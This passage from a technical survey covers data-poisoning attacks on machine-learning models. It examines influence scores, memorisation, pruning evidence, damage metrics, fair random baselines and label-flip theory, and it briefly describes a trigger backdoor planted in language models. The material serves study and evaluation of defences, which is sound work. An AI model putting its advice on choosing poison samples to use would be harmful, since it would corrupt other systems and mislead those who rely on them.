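The experiment was an early demonstration that a single inconspicuous training image can affect a model, but its conditions favoured the attacker. Koh and Liang retrained only the top layer of the network, which amounts to fitting a linear classifier to fixed features. They also knew the model, the data and the target, and used a separate training set to attack each test image. They expected larger training sets to be harder to attack. They didn't report how often the same kind of change to a randomly chosen image would have worked, so the 57% doesn't measure how much choosing the image helped.

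### Scores that take less computation

The simplest shortcut is gradient alignment, which replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix and so ignores how the other training samples counteract a change to the model. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) computes it as the similarity between the loss gradients of a training sample and a test sample. A high score means that a training step on one would also lower the loss on the other. The attacker needs a trained model and a target, but not the Hessian.

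Leaving out the curvature can be misleading. When Koh and Liang left it out for a classifier of handwritten ones and sevens, every training image of a seven appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a seven, although many of them hindered it. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models on web text and arithmetic and found that alignment measured at one moment in training had almost no correlation with the effect of removing data and retraining.

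Scores based on loss or confidence don't require a target. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, describe two that are measured for each sample over the whole training run. Confidence is the average probability the model gives to the true label over all epochs (passes through the training data), and variability is the standard deviation of that probability. A related score, EL2N, is the size of the prediction error after a short period of training, averaged over about ten networks.

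A forgetting event occurs when the model gets a sample right at one point in training and wrong later. The attacker only has to record, after each epoch, which samples the model gets right. Suppose a two-class model gives the true labels of three samples these probabilities over six epochs, where anything above 0.5 counts as right:

| Sample | Probability of the true label | Confidence | Variability | Forgetting events |
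|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Q | 0.3, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 2 |
| R | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |

R is the hardest sample by confidence, while Q is the hardest by variability and forgetting. R may have a wrong label that the model never learned. Counting forgetting events alone groups R with the easy sample P, so anyone who uses the count has to separate out the samples that the model never gets right. Li and colleagues used forgetting events to choose samples for a backdoor, which worked on 92.3% of triggered inputs, compared with 87.1% for random selection.

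### How well influence estimates hold up in deep networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, 2020) removed training samples one at a time, retrained the network and compared the real changes with the influence-function estimates. For handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.95 in a network with 2,600 parameters but only 0.24 in the much deeper ResNet-50. The correlation for ResNet-50 was higher, at 0.46, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, it stayed below 0.15 for both test images they tried.

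Some of the ImageNet failure may come from the measurement. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more epochs without removing anything, the loss on one test image changed by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph. In their small digit network, the estimates were also much more accurate for the most influential samples than for ordinary ones. That helps an attacker, who only needs to find the most influential samples.

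Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) show in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that, even in models as simple as logistic regression, standard influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing samples when the model has about as many parameters as samples, or more. They propose a correction that takes little extra computation.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoided the Hessian by tracing each sample's effect back through every step of the training run. When they removed random 1% portions of CIFAR-10, their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the real losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. However, this accuracy applies to one fixed run, with the same starting parameters and the same order of samples. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that training twice on the same data can produce different models.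 An attacker normally can't control the victim's random choices.

Lee and colleagues tested how much this matters by scoring blocks of training text with MAGIC, then removing some blocks and retraining. For their larger model, scores over windows of 100 training steps predicted the results well, with correlations from 0.86 to 0.99. For a full run of the smaller model, the correlations were only 0.17 to 0.22. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) likewise identifies the length of the run and the learning rate (the size of the training steps) as main sources of error in related methods.

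Lee and colleagues also scored the same blocks in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimizers (the rules for updating parameters). The correlation between the rankings was never higher than 0.09. A ranking that an attacker computes on a private copy of the model may therefore be nearly useless for the victim's run. Rankings of whole categories were more consistent. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were more than twice as common among the most helpful and most harmful blocks as in the data as a whole, and this pattern recurred across runs. An attacker might therefore be able to predict which kind of data matters but not which item. These results may not apply to large models or to wrong labels, because the models had at most 152 million parameters and the researchers removed blocks instead of corrupting them.

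Poisoning the chosen samples could also change the influence ranking used to choose them. According to *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025), adding noise to the training data or removing a few samples can reorder influence rankings considerably, especially in deep networks.

### Typical and atypical samples

Even a perfect ranking would leave the attacker with a trade-off. If the attacker corrupts a typical sample, the correct labels of its many neighbours contradict the corruption. An atypical sample has few neighbours, so the network tends to memorise its label even when it is wrong, but few test inputs resemble that sample.

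For example, suppose all twelve plotted points carry the label "car", and a classifier decides by vote, with each training sample's vote weighted by its similarity to the input, $2^{-d^2}$. If the attacker relabels E as "truck", an input at E's position is still classified as a car, because E's vote has a weight of 1 and its seven neighbours have a combined weight of 2.75. Relabelling L changes the prediction at L, because no other sample is near enough to affect the result. But only one of the twelve points lies there, so if test inputs are spread like the training data, about one in twelve is affected.

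Relabelling B, D and E, the three densest points, has a wider effect. It changes the prediction at their three positions and also at A, which keeps its correct label. In this toy case, changing the predictions in a typical region takes more altered labels than changing the prediction at an isolated point, but it causes more inputs to be misclassified. A neural network isn't a simple vote by similarity, so this example shows only that such an outcome is possible.

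Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured the memorisation half of the argument. They define the memorisation of sample $i$ as the difference between two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = p_{\text{with}}(i) - p_{\text{without}}(i)$$

Here $p_{\text{with}}(i)$ is the probability that a network trained on the full dataset classifies sample $i$ correctly, and $p_{\text{without}}(i)$ is the same probability when the training set lacks that sample. A difference near 1 means the network can't predict the label from the rest of the data. Feldman and Zhang measure a training sample's influence on a test sample as the same difference in the probability of classifying the test sample correctly.

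Feldman and Zhang estimated both quantities for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, by training 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For every image, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that hadn't. Images with scores near 0 were typical of their class, and those near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. Averaging over many networks also made the influence scores fairly stable. When they repeated the procedure with two separate batches of 2,000 networks, about 82% of the strongest training–test pairs in each batch appeared in the other. An attacker could use the same averaging to avoid the instability that Lee and colleagues found, but would have to train thousands of models.

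Memorised training images mainly affected a small set of test images. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs, involving 888 test images, in which a memorised training image strongly influenced a test image. Of the 888, 774 depended strongly on only one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on those 888 test images from 72.14% to 45.38%. Overall accuracy fell only from 76.06% to 73.52%, and almost all of that drop came from the same 888 images.

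This suggests that an attacker who wants one particular error could look for an unusual target that depends on a single training image, and that atypical samples are less useful for general damage because each causes few errors. Both points are inferences, because Feldman and Zhang removed images, whether correctly labelled or not, and didn't corrupt any. Their study doesn't show how far the effect of a wrong label on a typical image would spread.

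Koh and Liang's dog and fish experiment is weak evidence of how a whole network would memorise a corrupted image, because it kept the network's features fixed and retrained only the last layer. When Feldman and Zhang trained this way, 38 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. The fixed features had already placed unusual images close to others of their class.

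### Evidence from data pruning

Data pruning means discarding part of a training set while trying to keep the model accurate. Studies of pruning show which samples can be removed without much loss of accuracy, and so give indirect evidence about which ones the model depends on.

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) found in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that the best samples to keep depend on the amount of data. They analysed a simple linear classifier mathematically and found that it was best to keep easy samples, which lie far from the class boundary, when data were scarce, and hard samples, which lie close to it, when data were plentiful. They saw the same shift in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10. They explain that a model with little data must first learn the broad pattern, and hard samples can interfere with this. With plenty of data, the easy samples are redundant, and only the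 hard ones add detail about the boundary.

They also connected difficulty with representativeness through a score that groups images with k-means and treats those farthest from a cluster centre as the hardest. On ImageNet, it matched the best score that uses labels until they had discarded 20 to 30% of the images. The images closest to a cluster centre, which are representative in that sense, were therefore among the easiest for a large dataset to lose. This suggests that an attacker should prefer atypical samples when the dataset is large and typical ones when it is small. But pruning removes samples, while a mislabelled sample stays in the training set and works against the correctly labelled ones. A sample that is easy to do without could therefore still do harm once altered, as the four-day parcel did.

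*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) adds more conditions. It proves that, for a linear classifier with plentiful data, keeping hard samples is best if the labels come from an accurate source, while keeping easy samples is best if the source is poor but the method for judging difficulty is accurate. An attacker who doesn't know how good the victim's labels are can't tell which case applies.

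In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) report that the best choice of samples also depends on model size and training time. They trained language models on worked solutions to mathematics problems, choosing for each problem the solution to which the model initially assigned either the highest or the lowest probability. After one epoch, the likely solutions gave better results on nearly every test at every model size. After five, the unlikely solutions were better on six of ten tests for a model with 7 billion parameters and on nine of ten for one with 8 billion, while models with up to 4 billion still did better on most tests with the likely ones. If the same holds for corrupted data, an attacker who chooses samples by testing them on a small model could choose the wrong ones for a large model.

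Difficulty scores often don't beat random selection. In *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, Ayed and Hayou (2023) cite experiments in which random pruning did better than most existing methods when 30% of the data or less remained, and they explain theoretically why score-based methods fail there. Pandia and colleagues compared five difficulty scores with random selection for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a narrower task) two language models. Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best.

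Pandia and colleagues attribute this to coverage. They grouped the training data into clusters and measured how far each subset's cluster proportions differed from the full dataset's. This is closer to measuring how well a subset matches the distribution than to measuring coverage in the strict sense. Random subsets matched best, and larger mismatches went with lower accuracy, with correlations of −0.71 to −0.90 across models and tasks. Taking one sample from each of many clusters did about as well as random selection, or better, on single-task datasets. On a large mixture of different kinds of data, it did better than every other method when the subset was small.

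This suggests that, for an attacker who wants broad damage, a random poison set represents a uniform dataset fairly well, and that a sampling rule would help mainly when the data is varied and the budget is small. However, Pandia and colleagues trained only on the clean samples they chose, whereas a poisoned model also trains on all the remaining clean data, which can offset the poison's effect.

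## How to measure the damage and compare it fairly with random selection

Researchers can test a selection rule by training one model on data with poisoned samples chosen using the rule and another on data with poisoned samples chosen at random, then comparing the damage. The result can depend on how they measure damage and how many times they repeat the training.

### A measure for each goal

If an attacker wants to make a model worse in general, the obvious measure of damage is the fall in clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test samples that the model labels correctly. Lu and colleagues compared models trained on clean data with models trained on the same data plus a poison set. With a poison budget of 3%, their own attack lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a widely used image network, from 94.95% to 89.41% on CIFAR-10.

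Accuracy gives every test sample the same weight, so the largest classes dominate it. Macro-F1 gives every class the same weight, which suits broad attacks on unbalanced data. It combines two quantities for each class. Recall is the share of the class's test samples that the model labels correctly, and precision is the share of the samples given that label that really belong to the class. The F1 score of a class is

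$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which is low if either quantity is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all classes.

When the attack aims at one class, recall on that class shows the damage most directly. If the attacker also wants a particular wrong answer, the better measure is the attack success rate, the share of targeted or triggered test inputs that get that answer. For example, if the attacker wants ambulances labelled as cars, an ambulance labelled as a bus lowers the recall but doesn't count as a success. The researcher should measure the same rate on a clean model, which may mistake a few ambulances for cars anyway.

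For a backdoor, the attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) leaves out inputs that already belong to that class, because counting them could make a model with no backdoor look compromised. If a tenth of the test images show cars and the model recognises 90% of them, those correct answers would add nine percentage points to the success rate of an attack that aims for "car".

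Language models produce text instead of labels, so damage to them has to be measured differently. The main backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted made models write gibberish. They measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. In a separate experiment, they tested phrases that resembled the trigger to check that the model did not respond to them.

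A high attack success rate means little without the clean accuracy, because if the attacker's target label is "car", a broken model that labels everything "car" would score 100%. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Among those from AI conferences, about 65% reported the attack success rate but only 48% reported clean accuracy. For security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%.

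### Why overall accuracy hides a narrow attack

Overall accuracy is an average of the recall on each class, weighted by the class's share of the test data. With $\pi_c$ for the share of class $c$ and $r_c$ for its recall,

$$A = \sum_c \pi_c\, r_c$$

If an attack changes the recall on only one class $t$, every other term stays the same, and the loss of accuracy is

$$\Delta A = \pi_t \left(r_t^{\text{before}} - r_t^{\text{after}}\right) \le \pi_t$$

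If an attack lowers recall on only one class, overall accuracy can't fall by more than that class's share of the test data, because recall can't fall by more than 100 points. For example, if the class makes up 3% of the test data and its recall falls by 96 points, overall accuracy falls by $0.03 \times 96$, or about 2.9 points.

Suppose a test set has 6,000 photographs of cars, 3,700 of buses and 300 of ambulances. A clean model gets all of them right. After an attack, it labels 288 of the ambulances as cars.

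| Measure | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 100% | 97.1% |
| Macro-F1 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Recall on ambulances | 100% | 4% |
| Attack success rate, ambulance to car | 0% | 96% |

The attack shows up in macro-F1 here because there are only three classes. With 100 classes of equal size, complete failure on one class would lower either accuracy or macro-F1 by only about one point, so a researcher would have to check each class separately.

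The bound depends on the targeted class's share of the test data. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025), a study of vehicle sounds, instead uses the class's share of the training data, which gives the same figure only if the two sets have the same proportions. The bound also assumes that the other classes keep their recall, so an attack that damages them too can exceed the bound.

Attacks on single inputs are even harder to detect from test accuracy. One new error in a test set of 10,000 lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. A backdoor can leave accuracy unchanged, because the clean test set contains no triggers. In one of Khan and Abusaqer's experiments, on handwritten digits, a backdoor worked on every triggered test image, while clean accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point.

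### Matching the two attacks

In a fair test of a selection rule, the chosen and random poison sets differ only in how the attacker picked the samples. Both attacks must have the same budget and make the same kind of alteration, and the victim must train the same type of model in the same way. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that published comparisons often failed to meet these conditions. For example, one paper limited how far its own attack could change any pixel but compared it with an older attack that had no such limit.

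The victim's training method can matter as much as the attack. When Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated two attacks under roughly their original conditions, the attacks succeeded in 92% and 88% of trials. With a more common training method that included randomly flipped and cropped images, the rates fell to 51% and 19%. If the chosen set were tested on a victim trained one way and the random set on a victim trained the other way, the training method could easily affect the results more than the selection did.

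The random baseline also needs to use the same wrong labels as the attack it is compared with. Lu and colleagues' baseline for handwritten digits replaced each label $y$ with $10-y$. As written, this rule leaves every five correctly labeled, so the baseline corrupts fewer samples than its budget allows.

### Count, share and class

Within one experiment, both attacks use the same training set, so equal numbers of poisoned samples are also equal shares of the data. The choice between number and share matters when comparing results from datasets of different sizes. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used made up 0.0035% of the training text for their smallest model and 0.00016% for their largest, yet had a similar effect on both. The attacker would have needed more than 5,000 documents to poison the same share of the largest model's text, so a comparison at equal shares would have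 made that model seem much easier to poison.

Neither the number of poisoned samples nor their share of the training set is a suitable unit for every attack. Lu and colleagues held the share at 3% and enlarged the training set, which also increased the number of poisoned samples, but the two attacks they tested became weaker. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the share at 1% and found no consistent trend. One attack did better than another at some dataset sizes and worse at others. A study should therefore report both the number of altered samples and the size of the training set, so that readers can calculate the share. For text, it should also report the length of the altered documents, because a selection rule that favours long documents corrupts more text than random selection does with the same number of documents.

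A budget can also be small overall but large within one class. In Dahme's experiment, 48 wrong labels were 0.5% of the training data but about 26% of the class under attack. Abad and colleagues could not give all their attacks the same overall budget because one attack altered images from a single class, and an entire class is only 1% of CIFAR-100 and about 0.1% of ImageNet.

For an attack on one class, the random baseline should usually draw from that class. Suppose a training set of 10,000 photographs includes 300 ambulances, and a rule selects 60 of them to relabel as cars. Sixty photographs drawn at random from the whole set would include only about two ambulances, so the rule would easily do more damage to that class, mainly because it alters more ambulances. Comparing the rule with 60 ambulances drawn at random shows whether the ones it selects do more damage than others would. A researcher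 can run both baselines to separate the effect of targeting the class from the effect of choosing particular examples within it.

### How many random draws and training runs

The damage from random selection varies from draw to draw. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), different poison sets from the same pool produced backdoors with success rates from 3% to 80%, so comparing against a single weak random draw could make almost any selection rule look good.

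Even on the same data, results vary with the seed, the number that determines a run's starting parameters and sample order. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, trained nine combinations of network and dataset 50 times each on clean data. The standard deviation of the final accuracy ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 percentage points, and was 0.14 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

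Some papers report an error bar that reflects only the limited number of test samples. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language-model training, a 1,000-question test had a sampling error of ±3.4 points, but the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. Testing one model on more questions would not have reduced that variation.

Suppose a researcher draws $R$ random poison sets and trains $S$ models on each. Let $\sigma_{\text{draw}}$ be the standard deviation between poison sets and $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ the standard deviation between training runs on the same set. The standard error of the average, which measures how far it is likely to be from the true average for random selection, is

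$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{draw}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{RS}}$$

When the number of training runs is limited, drawing a new random set for each run gives a more precise estimate of the average success rate than reusing one set. If success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points between sets and 5 points between runs on the same set, training ten models on one random set gives a standard error of 10.1 points. Training one model on each of ten random sets reduces it to 3.5 points with the same computation.

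If the selection rule involves no chance, as with herding, the researcher needs to vary only the seed used to train the victim model. If the rule starts from random cluster centres or scores samples with a newly trained model, the researcher should also rerun the selection each time they train the victim.

Researchers can use the same seeds for chosen and random attacks, so that each pair of models has the same starting parameters and sample order. If a seed makes both attacks more damaging, subtracting one result from the other partly cancels its effect. The benefit may be small, because training on different samples can quickly make the two networks diverge.

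### Ten pairs of models

Suppose a researcher trains ten such pairs, with a new random poison set each time. The chosen attack lowers accuracy by 1.2 points more than the random one on average, and the ten differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference is

$$1.2 \pm 2.262 \times \frac{1.5}{\sqrt{10}} = 1.2 \pm 1.07$$

or about 0.1 to 2.3 points. The factor 2.262 comes from the $t$ distribution, which allows for the uncertainty of a standard deviation estimated from only ten pairs. The chosen attack probably does more damage, but its real advantage could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. With the same average and standard deviation from only three pairs, the interval would run from −2.5 to 4.9 points, and the researcher could not even tell which attack was stronger.

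The number of runs also limits how small a difference an experiment can detect. Using a formula from Huang, adapted to paired runs, the smallest difference that $n$ pairs would detect 80% of the time is about $2.8 \times 1.5/\sqrt{n}$ points, or 1.3 points for ten pairs. Ten pairs would therefore miss a real 1.2-point advantage more than 20% of the time, so finding no significant difference would not show that selection is useless.

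An average success rate can also hide large differences between targets. In one experiment in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the average was 79%, but 17% of the attacks succeeded less than 40% of the time.

### The best of ten

Researchers often try several versions of a selection rule and report the one that works best, which can make a worthless rule look effective. Suppose a rule's poison sets are no better than random ones, and success rates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 8 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of ten versions would score about 62%. The rule would then seem to add 12 points over random selection.

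If the ten results differ only because of randomness in training, this advantage will disappear when the researcher retrains on the winning set, which will average 50%. If some poison sets really are better, part of the advantage will remain. For example, if half of the variance comes from the sets and half from training, the winning set will average about 56% on new runs. An attacker could exploit real differences between sets by testing random ones and keeping the best, though each test takes a training run.

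The remedy is to give both attacks the same number of tries. The researcher should compare the best of ten chosen sets with the best of ten random ones, then retrain on both winners with new seeds. *Witches' Brew* (2020), a study of attacks on single images, took a similar precaution on CIFAR-10, using one group of random seeds to tune its attack and another to evaluate it.

Huang's study shows that choosing and evaluating a predictor on the same runs can be misleading. Huang looked for records from early in training that could predict a run's final accuracy and so make comparisons more precise. When Huang chose the best record in a category using all 50 runs and tested it on those same runs, it seemed to improve precision in 44 of 45 cases. When Huang chose the record using some of the runs and tested it on the others, it made precision worse in 39 of the 45.

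### What published evaluations leave out

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) recommend repeated trials that vary the data, the starting parameters and the training settings. They acknowledge that this takes a prohibitive amount of computing and that researchers take shortcuts. Poisoning studies differ widely in how many repeats they run.

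| Evaluation | Repeats behind each main result | Spread reported |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and Abusaqer | One run with a fixed seed | None |
| Lu and colleagues | Three runs of their own attack and of one rival | Standard deviation for those two |
| Souly and colleagues | Three training seeds | Lowest and highest result |
| *Diversity Matters* | Five runs of selection and training | Standard deviation |
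| *Witches' Brew* | Usually ten random choices of classes, target and images | Standard error |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | 100 trials, or 25 in the most expensive test | Standard error |

Khan and Abusaqer's results show the problem with single runs. When they gave random wrong labels to 5%, 10% and 20% of a set of clothing pictures, the accuracy of a random forest model fell by 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 points respectively. Real damage is unlikely to shrink as wrong labels increase, so these differences are probably mostly noise. Their larger effects are more credible, such as the seven-point fall for a simpler model trained on handwritten digits with 20% wrong labels.

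The smallest effects in Lu and colleagues' study are also hard to interpret. Wrong labels lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.16 points. If their training runs varied as much as Huang's, the difference between two clean runs would have a standard deviation of 0.20 points, so the wrong labels may have had no effect. Another attack in their study appeared to raise a network's accuracy by 0.42 points.

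Attack success rates can be noisier than accuracy. Abad and colleagues ran one backdoor attack ten times against each of several defences. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half. A researcher who chose the number of runs based on accuracy alone would train too few models.

For attacks on a single input, each trial either succeeds or fails, so the standard error of a success rate $p$ over $N$ trials is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. At a success rate of 69%, the standard error is 15 percentage points with ten trials and 4.6 with 100. Schwarzschild and colleagues reported that the papers they examined had used as few as ten trials. One of those papers also tested only one pair of classes, ships and frogs, and success rates changed dramatically with randomly drawn pairs.

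Schwarzschild and colleagues then gave every attack the same random choices of targets and images. The attack that had succeeded in 92% of trials now succeeded in 22% when the victim retrained only the last layer of a network, and in about 1% when the victim trained the whole network from scratch. Because the benchmark picks the images at random for every attack, it compares ways of altering images but not ways of choosing them.

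*Diversity Matters* (2026) compares rules for choosing which images to poison in a backdoor attack, including random selection. It holds the rest of the attack fixed and uses the same seeds for every rule. Some of its poison sets contain only 20 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, so each choice matters. But with five paired runs, the average difference must exceed about 1.24 times the standard deviation of the differences for a 95% confidence interval to exclude zero. The study presents its averages and paired differences as descriptions of the runs, not as formal tests.

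## Wrong labels: random flips against chosen flips

Label flips are the simplest setting for studying how poisoned samples are chosen. Theorists studied wrong labels long before anyone attacked a neural network, and they found a large difference between random errors and errors an adversary chooses.

### What theory guarantees

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, analysed a learner that must pick one rule from a finite list on which one rule is right. Noise reverses each label independently with probability $\eta$, and the learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. A rule that is wrong on a share $d$ of inputs disagrees with a noisy label if the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round. The probability of a disagreement is

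$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta)$$

For the right rule, $d$ is zero, so it disagrees with a share $\eta$ of the labels. Every other rule disagrees more often on average as long as $\eta$ is below one half. With 20% of labels wrong, the right rule disagrees with 20% of them and a rule with a 10% error rate disagrees with 26%. With 40% wrong, the figures are 40% and 42%, so the learner needs many more samples to tell the two rules apart. By Angluin and Laird's argument, the following number of samples is enough to find a rule with error of at most $\varepsilon$ among $N$ rules, with probability $1-\delta$:

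$$m = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

For 1,000 rules, a target error of 10% and 95% confidence, 100 samples are enough if the labels are clean. About 5,900 are enough if 20% of the labels are wrong, and about 53,000 if 40% are wrong.

An adversary can do far more damage with far fewer errors. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, let an adversary replace each sample with probability $\eta$ by anything it likes. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ on each class unless

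$$\eta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

which is about 9% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The result covers almost any set of rules, and according to *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, it holds however many samples the learner has.

The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. In one, prize offers are spam and newsletters are legitimate, and in the other it is the reverse. Whichever type is spam makes up 10% of all spam, and the rest is ordinary advertising. The adversary controls one in eleven of the samples labelled "spam" and fills them with the type that is really legitimate. In both situations, the learner then sees one eleventh prize offers, one eleventh newsletters and nine elevenths advertising. The adversary does the same to the legitimate mail. If the learner guesses wrong, it misses 10% of the spam, and if it labels both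 types as spam, it misclassifies 10% of the legitimate mail. More data wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same.

The gap between 50% and 9% arises because random errors are spread over all the data, where correct labels outnumber them, while an adversary can concentrate errors on the inputs that distinguish two rules. But Kearns and Li's adversary can also rewrite the inputs, so the comparison doesn't show what chosen label flips can do alone. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that if an adversary flips a share $\eta$ of the labels, the lowest error that any learner can guarantee is $2\eta$, provided the learner always gives the same answer for the same input.

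Suppose one newsletter makes up 10% of all mail and the adversary flips the labels on half its copies, which is 5% of the data. If the same number of flips fell at random, about 19 in 20 copies would keep the right label. With the chosen flips, the newsletter is labelled "spam" and "legitimate" equally often, so a learner that gives every copy the same label may pick the wrong one, an error of 10%. A learner that picks a label at random for each copy would be wrong on half of them, an error of 5%. Blanc proves that randomised learners can get arbitrarily close to $\eta$ in general. Learners that don't randomise can do nearly as well if no single input makes up a noticeable share of the data.

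### What choosing the samples adds in theory

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a theoretical comparison of chosen and random selection. In both of its models, the adversary can change its samples in any way. The samples are selected at random under malicious noise, while under nasty noise the adversary sees the whole dataset and picks them.

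When a fraction $\eta$ of the samples is corrupted, the best guaranteed error for learners that give fixed answers and must work on any distribution of inputs is $\eta/(1-\eta)$ if the corrupted samples are chosen at random and $2\eta$ if an adversary chooses them. With 5% of the samples corrupted, those errors are 5.3% and 10%. For learners that may answer at random, Blanc's figures are 2.6% and 7.5%. Letting the adversary choose the samples therefore multiplies the worst-case error by about two for learners that give fixed answers and about three for those that may answer at random.

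This result assumes unlimited computing time. Blanc and colleagues also studied algorithms that must finish in a reasonable time and need to work on only one known distribution. For any factor $r$, they constructed a task that such an algorithm can learn when a share $\eta$ of the samples is picked at random for corruption, but that no such algorithm can learn even to 51% accuracy when the adversary picks a share of only $\eta/r$. The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption, and the tasks are artificial. For algorithms that ignore contradictory samples, meaning that adding the same input once with each label never changes their output, the tolerable rates differ by at most about a factor of two.

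### Why these limits don't predict a network's loss

Angluin and Laird's guarantee covers a learner that finds the rule with the fewest disagreements with the training labels. They showed that this search is intractable in general, and neural network training doesn't perform it. With enough training, a large network can memorise all the wrong labels.

The number of samples the theorem requires is also far too large to be useful. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each can represent up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ rules. With 20% of labels wrong and a target error of 10%, the formula gives about 12 billion samples. Networks often learn from far fewer, so the formula can't predict how accurate a network will be.

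The limits on adversarial errors are worst-case results. An adversary can force a certain error under some arrangement of data and rules, but a real dataset may contain nothing like the newsletter that makes up a tenth of all mail. The limits also don't rule out a poorly chosen learner doing much worse than the best possible one.

### One wrong label on a number line

A ten-sample example can show how much the effect of wrong labels depends on the learner. The lower class contains −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the upper class contains 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. A nearest-mean rule assigns an input to the class with the closer average. The averages are 0 and 6, so the boundary is at 3. The boundary is also at 3 for a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training sample, and for a rule that takes a majority vote among the three closest samples.

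The attacker flips one label in the lower class. Assuming that every input below 3 really belongs to that class, the rules then misclassify these ranges:

| Flipped sample | Nearest mean | Nearest neighbour | Vote of three neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 to 3 | −0.5 to 0.5 | None |
| −2 | 2.58 to 3 | Everything below −1.5 | None |
| 2 | 2.42 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 | 2 to 3 |

Under the nearest-mean rule, the choice of which label to flip hardly matters. Flipping −2 lowers the upper class's average the most, from 6 to 4.67, but it also raises the lower class's average to 0.5, which partly cancels the boundary's shift. Flipping 2 lowers both averages and moves the boundary slightly further.

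The choice matters much more under the nearest-neighbour rule, because each flip damages a different region. Flipping 2 changes the predicted class over a range one and a half times as wide as flipping 0 does, since no other sample lies between 2 and 4. But if the lower class's test inputs were spread evenly from −2.5 to 2.5, each of the three flips would cause errors on 20% of them, and the attacker would gain nothing by choosing. Flipping 2 causes more errors than the other flips only if some test inputs fall in the gap between the classes.

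When the three nearest neighbours vote, flipping the label of sample 0 does no damage, because correctly labelled neighbours outvote it everywhere. Sample 0 is the most representative of its class by any of the usual definitions. Flipping the label of sample 2 still does damage, because near the boundary one of the other two voters comes from the upper class and gives the wrong label a majority.

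### Early attacks on support vector machines

Label-flip attacks began with spam filters. According to *BadLabel* (2023), Barreno and colleagues deliberately labelled legitimate emails as "spam" in 2010. Much of the later work used support vector machines (SVMs), which draw the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes. Only the support vectors, which are the samples on the margin, inside it or on the wrong side, affect the boundary.

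*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a 2011 study in which Biggio and colleagues poisoned SVMs with both random and chosen label flips. The chosen flips did damage even when the learner used a training method designed to be robust. Lu and colleagues explain that such attacks flip samples that are not support vectors. These samples don't affect the decision boundary while their labels are correct, but a flip puts them on the wrong side of it and is likely to make them support vectors.

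Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, made the clearest of the early comparisons. (The work itself dates from around 2014.) They tested four ways of choosing flips, all of which use the classifier to predict or measure the damage:

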